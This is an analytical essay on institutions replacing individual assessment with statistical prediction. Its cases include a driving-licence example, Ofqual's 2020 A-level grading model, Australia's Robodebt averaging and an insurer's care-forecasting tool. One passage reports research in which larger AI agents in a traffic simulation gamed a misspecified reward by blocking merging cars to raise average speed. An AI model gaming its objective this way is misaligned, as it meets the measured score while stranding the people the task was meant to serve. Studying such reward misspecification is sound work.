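# When prediction from group data replaces individual assessment: what people wanted, and whether an AI system could infer it

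## Judging a person and predicting a person

Schools, courts, employers, insurers and welfare offices often make decisions about people they hardly know. *Individual assessment* means deciding about a person from evidence of that person's own work, conduct, condition or need. A teacher does this by reading a student's essay, a doctor by examining a patient, and a caseworker by visiting a home. *Population prediction* means deciding about a person from a statistical pattern in data about other people, as an insurer does when it bases a nineteen-year-old's price on the claims of other young drivers with sports cars.

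Institutions that switch from assessment to prediction usually have a decent reason, because the prediction is right more often. It has higher *aggregate accuracy*, the share of decisions that are right across everyone the institution decides about. A switch can raise aggregate accuracy and still take away something people wanted from the old procedure, such as each person getting what they deserve. If nobody wrote that wish down, an AI system that designs or runs the new procedure has to infer it from other evidence. This is hard partly because people who object to a forecast may be objecting to different things.

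Humans and machines both judge individuals and make predictions about them from group data. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, separates software that applies existing rules, software that imitates past human judgements, and software that learns to predict an outcome. An essay-marking program that imitates teachers still marks the candidate's own essay, though perhaps badly, since it may reward long words. An admissions officer who goes by the reputation of the applicant's school is making a population prediction without a computer. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined the term "predictive optimization" for decisions about individuals based on a machine-learned forecast of a future outcome. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 systems that might fit.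 Population prediction is a wider category that also includes hand-made tables and models that estimate a person's present ability, like the one that set school grades in 2020.

### Every assessment infers something

A driving examiner watches someone drive for less than an hour and judges how they will drive for decades. That judgment is itself a generalisation, because it assumes that people who drive well in tests tend to drive well afterwards. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, takes this point from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer. An employer who stops treating smoking as a sign of low productivity and tests applicants instead must still generalise from test scores to behaviour on the job, and some people who do badly on the test would have worked well.

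The epidemiologist Bradford Hill said much the same of medicine in 1952, in a passage quoted in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025). He argued that if every patient really were unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients would be as useless as a statistician's table. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued the opposite ten years earlier. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes lie in the pattern of his own life. Allport may be right about the causes, but a parole board cannot see all of them, so it has to rely partly on other cases.

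The difference between judging a person and predicting a person is partly a matter of degree. Some insurers lower their prices for customers who install a recorder in the car and drive carefully. The price then depends on the customer's own driving, but the insurer can only interpret one driver's braking by comparing it with other drivers' braking and their accidents. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) treats individualisation as a matter of how much information a rule uses. A rule that takes in more of a person's circumstances is more individualised and should produce fewer exceptions, meaning people for whom a generally good rule gives the wrong result.

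The difference also lies in the kind of evidence used, though, not only in degree. An insurer that records driving and one that prices by postcode may use equally many variables, but the first has a sample of the customer's own driving, while the second mostly has a record of what the neighbours did. Both still have to generalise from their evidence to set a price. Plenty of evidence falls in between. The number of lessons a learner has taken, for example, is a fact about the learner but not a sample of their driving.

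### Desert, need and risk

*Desert* is what a person is owed because of what they did, achieved or are responsible for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* article gives its structure as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is the person, M the treatment and B the fact about the person that supports the claim. For example, a student deserves a high grade in virtue of having written a good paper.

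The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* entry sets out several limits that philosophers have proposed on what B can be. B must be a fact about the person, the person must be responsible for it, and it must already be true of them, so nobody deserves punishment today for a crime he will commit next year. The second and third limits have critics, though the third is still the standard view. Against the second, diners poisoned by a careless restaurant seem to deserve compensation even though they are not responsible for being ill.

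Risk concerns what may happen, and people can be high risks through no doing of their own. Many US states limit how far car insurers may take account of events such as the death of a spouse or child, even though such events can make a claim more likely. Need differs from both risk and desert. A patient may need a kidney transplant whether or not he looked after his own kidneys, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry lists desert and need as separate criteria for distribution. The two can overlap, since people do say that a sick child deserves care. An examiner assesses achievement, a triage nurse assesses need, and a parole board assesses risk, so people who demand individual assessment are not always asking to be treated as they deserve.

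### A thousand driving-licence candidates

Wang and colleagues imagine a US state, West Dakota, that abolishes the minimum driving age and requires applicants to pass both a driving test and a statistical risk evaluation. The policy goes badly, mostly for practical reasons. For example, families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their scores, and the model works less well than its developers hoped. We can set these failures aside with a simpler example in which the forecast works.

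Suppose 1,000 people apply for a driving licence. An agency that decides by road test misjudges 100 of them, refusing some who would drive safely and licensing some who would not. It would misjudge 80 if it instead used a forecast based on each candidate's age, lessons taken and instructor's record. If the agency's only instruction is to minimise wrong decisions, it will adopt the forecast.

Recht calls this sort of result "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines the choice of method. If the agency scores itself on its average result, the best decision for each group of candidates with identical data depends only on how often people in that group drive safely. The agency should license everyone in a group where 70 in 100 drive safely, and refuse everyone in a group where only 40 in 100 do, including those 40. No candidate can then earn a licence by driving well.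 A refused candidate could move into a better group by buying more lessons, but this would work even if she learned nothing from them.

If people cared about that possibility, the agency's instruction was a case of *value misspecification*, which means giving a system an objective that leaves out or distorts something the people behind it care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a formal version. A human cares about several attributes of the world, a robot's objective mentions only some of them, and limited resources mean that getting more of one attribute eventually means giving up some of another. They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. As long as any of it is left above that minimum, the robot can trade a little away for more of something its objective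 mentions. Road tests use up examiners' time, so the number of candidates who take one falls from 1,000 to zero. The proof depends on this trade-off, so an attribute that can be kept without giving up any of the others need not disappear.

The wish to be able to earn a licence is an *unstated constraint*, a condition that stakeholders expect a decision to meet but did not write into the objective. Nobody needed to write it down while every candidate took the road test. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks such omissions are normal. He follows the policy scholar Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract and instead discover them by choosing between concrete policies. With an algorithm, people have to specify the values first. Narayanan reports that the move to algorithms for allocating donor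 organs has favoured utilitarian aims, such as saving the most lives, over considerations such as what patients deserve, apparently without much public debate.

### Three diagnoses of an objection

If the agency adopts the forecast and people object, one diagnosis is *wrong target*. A model's *target* is the quantity its builders set it to predict, which may differ from what the decision should track. West Dakota's developers cared about accidents, but accidents are rare, so they used speeding violations instead. Wang and colleagues list eight real systems with similar gaps, including a child-protection tool that is meant to gauge maltreatment but predicts foster placement or repeated referrals. Another is ImpactPro, which selected patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because costs reflect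 access to care as well as illness. The remedy is a better target, unless the health system really did want to save money. In that case, as *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out, the objection is to its goal.

AI systems that build such models also make target errors. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code predicting how people would fare without an intervention, using records in which many had received one. Patients who got intensive care look low-risk in such records partly because the care worked. Without a hint, none of the six older models accounted for this in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks, while the five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. Another 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses mentioned the problem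 in the text but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of responses accounted for the effect of the intervention.

Another diagnosis is *wrong error weights*, meaning that the objective counts some mistakes too lightly. Suppose the road test makes 100 errors, refusing 40 safe drivers and licensing 60 dangerous ones, while the forecast makes 80, refusing 60 safe drivers and licensing 20 dangerous ones. If a wrongful refusal counts *w* times as much as a wrongful licence, the weighted error total is 40*w* + 60 for the test and 60*w* + 20 for the forecast. The test does better when *w* exceeds 2. Someone who prefers the test for this reason objects only to counting the two kinds of error equally, not to forecasting.

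*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty objectives for AI agents into categories that partly match these. In "misweighting," the objective includes the right factors but weights them wrongly. In "ontological" errors, it measures a concept by the wrong quantity, much like a wrong target. One traffic simulation rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes, and the larger models learned to stop some cars from merging onto the highway. This raised the average speed but left those cars' passengers stuck on the ramp.

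The remaining diagnosis is *wrong basis*, meaning that the decision rests on the wrong kind of grounds. Suppose using a forecast led to licensing exactly the same people as the road test. Anyone who still wanted the road test would be objecting to the forecast's basis, not its targets or weights. This objection has no obvious place in Pan and colleagues' scheme, which compares objectives by the results they measure, because here the results are identical. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a different procedure with the same result can be objectionable. Philosophers dispute whether people have a claim to be assessed on the right kind of grounds.

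### A price or a prohibition

The simplest way to put the basis of a decision into the objective is to charge for ignoring it. Let the agency minimise

errors + λ × (people decided without assessment)

where λ (lambda) is the number of errors that one missing assessment is worth. The road test scores 100 + λ × 0 = 100. The forecast scores 80 + 1,000λ. The forecast has the lower total only if 1,000λ is less than 20, that is, if λ is below 20/1,000 = 0.02. At the threshold, assessing fifty people is worth one extra mistake.

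A finite λ means that people want assessment but would give it up for enough accuracy. At λ = 0.05, the agency should keep the road test for now, but switch if the forecast's errors fall below 50. It should also consider using the forecast for only some cases. If deciding 200 easy cases by forecast would remove 15 errors, the total would be 85 + 200 × 0.05 = 95, which is lower than the road test's 100.

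A *hard constraint* rules all of this out. It requires that nobody's case be decided without assessment, however much accuracy would improve. This is a demanding position, since the 20 extra errors may include dangerous drivers who hurt somebody, and anyone who holds it must keep to it even if the 20 becomes 200.

Researchers can estimate how much people value things that seem to have no price. Narayanan describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention before trial. The same method might be used to estimate λ for assessment, but not for respondents who refuse every trade.

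The wording of the second term also matters. Everyone in West Dakota takes a driving test, so a literal count of people who are judged without assessment is zero. But a good driver can pass the test and still be denied a licence because of the forecast. To protect what the candidates wanted, a constraint would have to say that good driving is enough to get a licence.

### What the evidence could settle

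Case reports of failed schemes record what people complained about and which repairs satisfied them. They rarely isolate one cause of the complaints, because a bad scheme often has a poor target and careless weights as well as no individual assessment. Statutes and judgments are better evidence where they require a decision about the individual and make no exception for accurate forecasts. This would suggest that lawmakers, at least, treat the basis of the decision as a hard constraint. Experiments can hold accuracy equal and vary only the basis, or raise the forecast's accuracy until respondents accept it, and so give a rough estimate of λ. Field comparisons show how many extra errors individual assessment causes in practice, if any, which can be compared with that estimate.

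Mathematics can help determine whether richer data would eliminate exceptions, and with them some of the complaints. Philosophical argument can test whether a claim to assessment is more than a claim to accuracy. Experiments with AI systems can show whether a machine can infer the constraint from past decisions or from a plain description of the task. Past decisions provide limited evidence of the constraint. An agency that keeps its road test in the example above has revealed only that its λ is at least 0.02. If λ is above 0.1, even a perfect forecast applied to all 1,000 candidates would score worse than the road test's 100. An agency that only ever chooses between testing everyone and forecasting everyone would therefore make the same choice under a penalty that high as under a prohibition. Partial replacement could distinguish the two. At λ = 0.12, a forecast that removed 15 errors by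 deciding 100 cases would bring the total to 85 + 12 = 97, so an agency applying the penalty would use it, while one bound by the prohibition would not.

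## School grades set by a statistical model in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. The main exams are GCSEs, which students take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and which decide most university places. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. About 275,000 students had entered for a total of some 718,000 A levels and still needed grades.

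Ministers told Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, that each student should get the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam, and that the national spread of grades should be similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual described how it tried to do this in an interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), published on the day the A-level results came out.

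Ofqual began by asking teachers for the grade they thought each student would have got. These grades were much too high to satisfy the second instruction. They would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day.

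Some of this gap would appear even if every teacher were honest and well informed, because the two instructions can conflict. Suppose a teacher has ten students she cannot tell apart, each with a 70% chance of an A and a 30% chance of a B. The most likely grade for each student is an A, but an exam would probably produce about seven As and three Bs. Matching that distribution means giving three students a B when an A was more likely, which makes the grades less accurate. Ten As would be right for seven students on average, while seven As and three Bs would be right for 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.8. So part of what students lost in 2020 came from keeping the national distribution stable, and better forecasting would not have prevented it.

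### How the model worked

Ofqual considered lowering all teachers' grades by the same amount, but this would have rewarded the schools that had exaggerated most. It also considered predicting each student's grade from their own earlier exam results. It rejected this second option partly because the predictions were too unreliable for individuals, and partly because overriding the teachers' view of their students might be "akin to profiling". Ofqual had noticed something like the constraint this reference is about, and thought it could respect it by predicting the grades of a whole class and letting teachers decide which student got which grade.

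To make this possible, teachers also ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual had good reason to trust the rankings more than the grades. In earlier research, about half of teachers' estimated grades were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low, but the estimates still correlated fairly strongly with the real results (0.76 to 0.85). A teacher who overestimates every student by one grade can still rank them correctly.

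The model started from the grades that a school's students had achieved in the subject in recent years. For A levels this meant 2017 to 2019, a period fixed in *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* (2020), the rules that exam boards had to follow. It then adjusted these shares if the new class had arrived with better or worse GCSE results than its predecessors. For each grade, the calculation was

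P = c + r(q − p)

where c is the share of the school's past students who reached that grade or better. The terms p and q are the shares one would expect for the past students and the new class, judging by their GCSE results and the national relationship between GCSEs and A levels. The difference between them is the adjustment, and r scales it down if some students have no GCSE results on file.

In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of past students got an A*. The expected share was 5.2% for those students and 6.5% for a new class of 35. With r at 0.89, the predicted share for the new class was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%. Since 7.9% of 35 is 2.8, the top three students got an A*.

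### The third student in a class of 27

The table leaves out the GCSE adjustment to make the effect on an individual easier to see. It shows a class of 27 with grades in the same proportions as those of the same school's 89 past students.

| Grade | Past students at this grade or better | Share of 89 | Share × 27 | Places at exactly this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 6.7% | 1.8 | 2 |
| A | 17 | 19.1% | 5.2 | 3 |
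| B | 38 | 42.7% | 11.5 | 7 |
| C | 66 | 74.2% | 20.0 | 8 |
| D | 79 | 88.8% | 24.0 | 4 |
| E | 85 | 95.5% | 25.8 | 2 |
| U | 89 | 100% | 27.0 | 1 |

Only two A* grades are available, so the third-ranked student gets an A whatever she knows. Someone at the bottom of the ranking has to fail, even if all 27 students would have passed.

These grades were provisional. Ofqual converted each student's position into a mark, with 100 marks to a grade and A* starting at 600, so that it could move the boundaries slightly to get the national totals right. The third student's mark depends on how far she sits between the bottom of the A grades (19.1%) and the bottom of the A* grades (6.7%). Her position is 2.5/27, or 9.3%, because the formula uses the midpoint of her place in the rank order. She is (19.1 − 9.3)/(19.1 − 6.7), or about 0.8, of the way up, so her mark is 580, calculated without using anything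 she wrote. She would get an A* only if the national boundary fell by 20 marks.

Her work could still affect her grade through the ranking. If her teacher thought she was better than the second student, she would move up and take the A* from that student. Ofqual knew that this gave schools a reason to favour some students over others. Some people take A levels as private candidates, using a school mainly as a place to sit the exam, and there were fears that teachers would rank them low to save the best grades for their own students. Ofqual took private candidates out of the main calculation and added them afterwards so that their grades would not lower anyone else's, but all other students still competed with each other for grades.

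No student could increase the number of good grades. If the whole class had worked unusually hard since its GCSEs, the model could not take that into account. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, an Ofqual study from December 2020, gives the example of a school where 48.5% of past biology students had got an A or better, and where teachers expected all of the 2020 students to do so. The teachers may well have been exaggerating, but the school may also have changed, and Ofqual conceded that statistics could not distinguish between these explanations.

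The model combined an individual assessment, the ranking of students, with a population prediction, the number of each grade available. Nobody outside the school checked the ranking against the students' work.

### Small classes

A school's past results are a poor guide when only a few students take a subject, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of current students and the number of past ones, an average that is closer to the smaller number. At 5 or below, students got their teachers' grades. Above 15, Ofqual used only the model to set the spread of grades. Between those values, it blended the two. For example, a class of 8 in a school with 24 past students has a harmonic mean of 12, so Ofqual gave 30% of the weight to the teachers' grades and 70% to the model.

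This was statistically sensible, but because teachers' grades were generous, it also meant that students in small classes did better. Among students with GCSE records, the share getting an A* in Latin was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In mathematics, where most classes are large, it was 0.2 points above. Ofqual could have lowered grades in larger classes to offset the difference and keep the national totals on target, but decided that this would be unfair to those classes. Critics pointed out that small classes are more common in private schools.

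### How accurate was it?

Ofqual tested eleven versions of the model by predicting the 2019 results as if they were unknown and counting how often the predicted grade was exactly right. The version it chose was right for 66% of A-level entries in biology, 57% in religious studies, 53% in drama and 50% in French. For GCSEs, its accuracy ranged from 75% in English language to 39% in music.

A close variant did slightly better in all eight of these subjects, but Ofqual rejected it because its predictions were more sensitive to the social make-up of a school. Ofqual was therefore willing to give up a little accuracy for other aims on its list. The list had five aims: the most likely grade for each student, a common method, no systematic advantage for any group, practicality for the exam boards, and a method that was easy to explain. It did not include a grade based on the student's own work,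 or a grade that the student could influence.

Ofqual's summary gave a more flattering figure. In 51 of the 55 A levels tested, over 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual grade. This excludes schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. Including them lowers the figure to 41 of 55, according to the interim report's tables, although in practice many of those schools would have relied on teachers' grades. "Within one grade" is also a loose standard when there are only seven possible results, because a one-grade error can give a student a B when they need an A to take up a university place.

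A bigger problem is that Ofqual tested the model with perfect rankings. It had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it used the order of students' exam marks. In 2020 the rankings came from teachers, who make mistakes, so the model must have been less accurate than it was in the tests, though nobody knows by how much.

Ofqual could not directly test whether its model was more accurate than teachers, because there were no comparable teacher grades from earlier years. But its December study reproduces a table published by D. Dhillon in 2005, which compares about 61,000 teacher estimates with real A-level results in chemistry, English literature, history, mathematics and psychology. Adding up the matches shows that 49% of the estimates were exactly right. In Ofqual's tests on the same five subjects, the model was right between 61% and 68% of the time. I would not rely heavily on this comparison,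 because the years differ, Dhillon's data had no A*, and the model was given perfect rankings. Still, it suggests that Ofqual had some reason to think its model predicted grades better than teachers did.

Ofqual also compared the model with ordinary exam marking. Examiners disagree, especially about essays, and in a normal year many students get a different grade from the one the senior examiner would have given. Across subjects, the chance of getting the senior examiner's grade covered roughly the same range as the model's chance of being exactly right. On accuracy alone, the model should therefore be about as acceptable as marking. However, a student who suspects bad marking can ask someone to read her answers again, which was impossible in 2020 because there were no exam answers.

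### Results day

Students got their A-level results on 13 August. About 59% of the grades were the same as the teacher's, about 39% were lower, and about 2% were higher. Nearly all the changes were by a single grade. Nationally, the share of grades at A or above had gone up by 2.4 percentage points, so the results were by some way the most generous in recent years.

Students protested in the streets, some outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way. Every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, and the instruction about the national distribution no longer applied. GCSE results came out that week under the same rule. Because no student could end up below the teacher's grade, at least 37.7% of A-level grades must have been A or A*, compared with about a quarter the year before.

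Ofqual apologised for the distress it had caused. In September its chair, Roger Taylor, told a committee of MPs that it had been a fundamental mistake to believe the public would ever accept the approach. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, reviewed the episode in March 2021 and similarly thought it would have been extremely difficult for any model-based way of awarding grades to win public confidence in those circumstances. But it also drew lessons about openness and testing, where better preparation might have helped.

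### Looking for the students it had wronged

Before the results came out, people had worried about brilliant students at schools that had never had one. If nobody at a school had got an A* in three years, the model might be unable to award one there. Ofqual tried to find these students in advance so that it could correct their grades, and the December study reports the outcome.

In one method, Ofqual looked for students whose GCSE results were more than two standard deviations above the average for those taking the subject at their school, a level that about 2% of people would normally reach. It kept only those whom teachers had ranked first or second and whose calculated grade differed from the teacher's. This left about 2,500 A-level entries, or 0.4% of those with GCSE records. Another method used teachers' grades instead of GCSE results to identify unusual students, and flagged about 2,300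 entries, or 0.3%. Only 701 entries were on both lists, so two reasonable definitions of an exceptional student mostly identified different people.

Ofqual also could not tell whether the students it flagged had been treated badly. In one class of 20, the teacher gave the top student an A* and the model gave an A. The teacher's other grades were almost exactly in line with the model's, which suggests that the teacher judged carefully and the student lost out. In a class of 22, another top student also went from A* to A, but the teachers' grades there were on average more than a whole grade above the model's, so the reduction looked reasonable. Many cases were less clear than these two. Ofqual pointed out that two students could have identical records, rankings and teacher's grades, but only one would have got the A* in the exam. Later sections look at why this problem is not limited to Ofqual's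 filters.

The 0.3% and 0.4% include only unusually strong students who met some fairly arbitrary criteria, not everyone who got the wrong grade. If the model was as accurate in 2020 as in the 2019 tests, it gave between a third and a half of A-level students in the larger subjects a grade they would not have got in the exam, some too high and some too low. Most of these students were quite ordinary, so a search for outliers would not have found them.

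Ofqual concluded that it could not build a correction into the model and would have to rely on appeals. A school could submit evidence about a particular student, and if the model turned out not to suit her, she would normally get her teacher's grade, which was an individual assessment. The reversal came before anyone could use this process, so we do not know how well it would have worked or how many students would have had a school willing to appeal for them.

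### What were people objecting to?

The grades that replaced the model's after the reversal were predictions too, which makes it harder to establish that the revolt was a demand for students to get what they deserved. Teachers, like the model, had estimated what each student would have got in an exam that never happened. On the standard view of desert described earlier, a person can deserve something only because of facts that are already true, and nobody had done well or badly in the exam.

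Teachers knew the students and could draw on mock exams, coursework and two years of lessons, so their grades had a different basis from the model's. But the teachers' grades were also higher, and under the rule Ofqual adopted, nobody could lose by the change. A student who cared only about getting into university would have been just as pleased as one who cared about being judged on her work. Ofqual never tried scaling the teachers' grades down to the normal national distribution. If it had, and the protests had stopped anyway, that would have been good evidence that the protesters objected to the basis of the model's grades.

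Ofqual's autumn exams are weak evidence against the desert reading. Students unhappy with their grades could sit an exam to try to earn better ones. Far fewer entered than Ofqual had expected when it planned the exams, which it attributed to the generous grades students already had. A generous prediction seems to have been enough for most of them. But many already had university places by then, and sitting an exam months after leaving school is unappealing if the only reason is to show that a grade was earned.

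Ordinary years provide better evidence on the other side. In Dhillon's table, 36% of results were lower than the teacher had estimated, and about 9% were two or more grades away from the estimate. The share below the estimate was not much higher in 2020, at 39%. Yet students in ordinary years did not march on the Department for Education. They evidently tolerated disappointment on this scale when it followed an exam. Ofqual likewise concluded in its December study that people would not accept even a one-grade difference when no exam had given students a chance to show their ability.

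I find this fairly persuasive, but it does not settle how much students valued the opportunity. Ofqual was explaining its own failure and had not surveyed anyone to test the explanation. An exam gives students a result that depends on their own work, some control over that result, and someone other than the government to blame for it. It also treats students at struggling colleges and famous schools the same way, whereas the model tied students' grades to their school's past results. People may have objected to that as an unfair distribution of errors between schools. Ofqual's analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against poorer students, but protesters could still doubt this, and small classes did have an advantage.

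All three diagnoses from the previous section therefore fit to some extent. The target included an instruction to preserve the national distribution, which forced some grades down regardless of what the student was likely to have earned. The rule that replaced the model gave very heavy weight to avoiding grades that were too low and almost none to avoiding grades that were too high. Many people also seem to have thought that other students' records were the wrong basis for a grade. We can't tell from this case whether they would still have thought so if the model had been much more accurate, or as generous as the teachers.

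### The International Baccalaureate

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which offers a diploma at schools around the world, also cancelled its exams that spring. It calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and each school's past record. Unlike Ofqual, it used some of each student's own work, which its examiners had marked. Many students still received lower grades than they had expected, and thousands of people signed a petition.

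The Norwegian data protection authority took up the case in August 2020 and gave notice that it intended to order the IB to correct the grades. It objected mainly to the use of earlier students' results at the same school. A grade is supposed to describe one student's academic level, and the authority argued that other students' results were not relevant to that. In its preliminary view, using them made the grades both unfair and inaccurate under European data protection law. The IB revised its grades the same month, raising some and lowering none.

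The authority had no university place at stake and would have objected equally to a grade that was too high, so its argument is in one respect more informative than the protests. But this dispute, like the English one, eased with a more generous set of grades, so we can learn little from it about whether students shared the authority's reasons.

### Machines that mark real work

These problems are not an argument against having computers mark exams. Texas started using a program to score most written answers in its state tests in the 2023–24 school year, and people rescored about a quarter of them. Ofqual has been more cautious, and said in 2024 that its rules did not allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work. The practical case for using AI to mark exams is getting stronger, because the models available in 2026 are far more capable than those Texas and Ofqual had in mind.

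A program like this can also be unfair, for example to people who write in an unusual style. But it still marks the student's own essay, and a better essay should get a better grade, whatever the rest of the class has written. If the student thinks the grade is wrong, a teacher can read the essay and judge whether it is, whereas the third student in the class of 27 had no work to hand in.

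## Welfare debts, care cover and fraud checks decided from averages and forecasts

Unlike the students of 2020, who had no exam scripts to reread, people who claim benefits or need nursing care usually have evidence about themselves, such as payslips, medical notes or bank statements. An agency that decides their cases from an average or a forecast leaves out evidence it could get. In Australia, an agency used averages to decide that people owed welfare debts. In the United States, a lawsuit depends on whether a forecast was used to end people's care or only to help staff plan it. In Amsterdam, the city used a forecast to choose which welfare applications to investigate.

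### An annual income divided by 26

Australian welfare payments depend on what a claimant earns each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The department took people's incomes from tax records, spread them evenly over the relevant period, and compared the result with the earnings they had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, it asked for an explanation, and people who could not supply enough information were given a debt.

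Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claims benefits only when she has no work. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 each time. If the benefit were A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned (an invented rule, to keep the sums simple), an income of A$1,000 would reduce it to zero. She would seem to owe all 13 payments, or A$6,500, although she actually owes nothing.

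Suppose a man earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid it whenever he claimed. His tax record would also show A$26,000, so the calculation cannot distinguish him from her, although their payslips would.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay. But Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, pointed out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

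Robodebt divided a claimant's own income by 26 and treated the average as what they had actually earned each fortnight. Only the assumption of steady pay came from elsewhere, so this was not strictly a population prediction. The calculation had nothing to fit or adjust, so nobody optimised it for accuracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which Whiteford advised, found that averaging as the department used it neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. Robodebt is therefore not evidence of whether people would reject a statistic that was usually right, though Ofqual's model was a closer test of that.

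### A requirement that was already in the law

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

It is unusually clear in this case what people were entitled to expect. Beach's judgment quotes the Royal Commission's report on legal advice from late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, stressed that the legislation required officials to consider a claimant's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would have to change. By early March, the proposal for cabinet contained no legal warning or mention of averaging, and it included a false statement that the way of assessing income would stay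 the same. The proposal was part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Tribunals later rejected averaging as proof of a debt in many cases, but the department continued the practice.

The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

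Of the three diagnoses, wrong target fits best, because the department calculated average income when the law called for income in the fortnight of the claim. The error weights were also wrong, because the department evidently gave little weight to the risk of making people repay money they had never owed. This could happen to someone who could no longer find old payslips, and some of the supposed overpayments dated back to 2010–11. The wrong-basis diagnosis adds little, because using people's actual fortnightly earnings would have resolved the complaint.

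The requirement was also stated in the legislation, where an AI system asked to design the scheme could have found it. If the system had relied on the cabinet proposal instead, it would have been misled, as the cabinet was.

The government first settled with claimants in 2021, for about A$112 million. Documents that emerged through the Royal Commission then supported a further claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reported that about 125,000 people had registered. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* said the first payments should go out before the end of 2026.

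Most eligible claimants can choose between a flat payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. The assessment may bring much more money, but it requires evidence and could take until July 2028, whereas the flat payments should be complete by February 2027. Beach thought this struck the right balance between efficiency and individual attention. The choice is an alternative to both the price and the prohibition discussed earlier, because claimants decide for themselves whether an assessment is worth the trouble.

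### Forecasting a stay in a nursing facility

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. Both pay for post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. To qualify for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, a patient must, among other things, need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice she can get only there.

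The insurer UnitedHealthcare manages this care through naviHealth, a company with the same owner. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, estimates how much function a patient may regain, how much therapy and help at home she will need, her risk of returning to hospital, how long she will stay, and where similar patients went afterwards. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by the estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs, alleges that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million.

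Lokken was 91 when he fell at home and broke his leg and ankle, and his doctor recommended physical therapy (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). The insurer stopped paying for his care in 2022. The plaintiffs allege that it stopped paying for his care, and for that of many others, because of the forecast.

A forecast like this may be good for planning but a bad rule for ending care. Suppose the tool predicts that each of 100 similar patients entering a facility will need 17 days of care. If half need longer and half need less, no other single number would have a smaller average error in days. A nurse can use the forecast to arrange home help for day 17 and change the booking if recovery is slow. But an insurer that stops paying on day 17 cuts off about 50 people who still need care.

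The plaintiffs allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, and disciplined or fired those who didn't. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* traces the 1% target to internal documents reported by STAT, a health news outlet. For a stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. The target would be less strict if managers applied it to an employee's average over many patients, because stays longer than forecast could then offset shorter ones.

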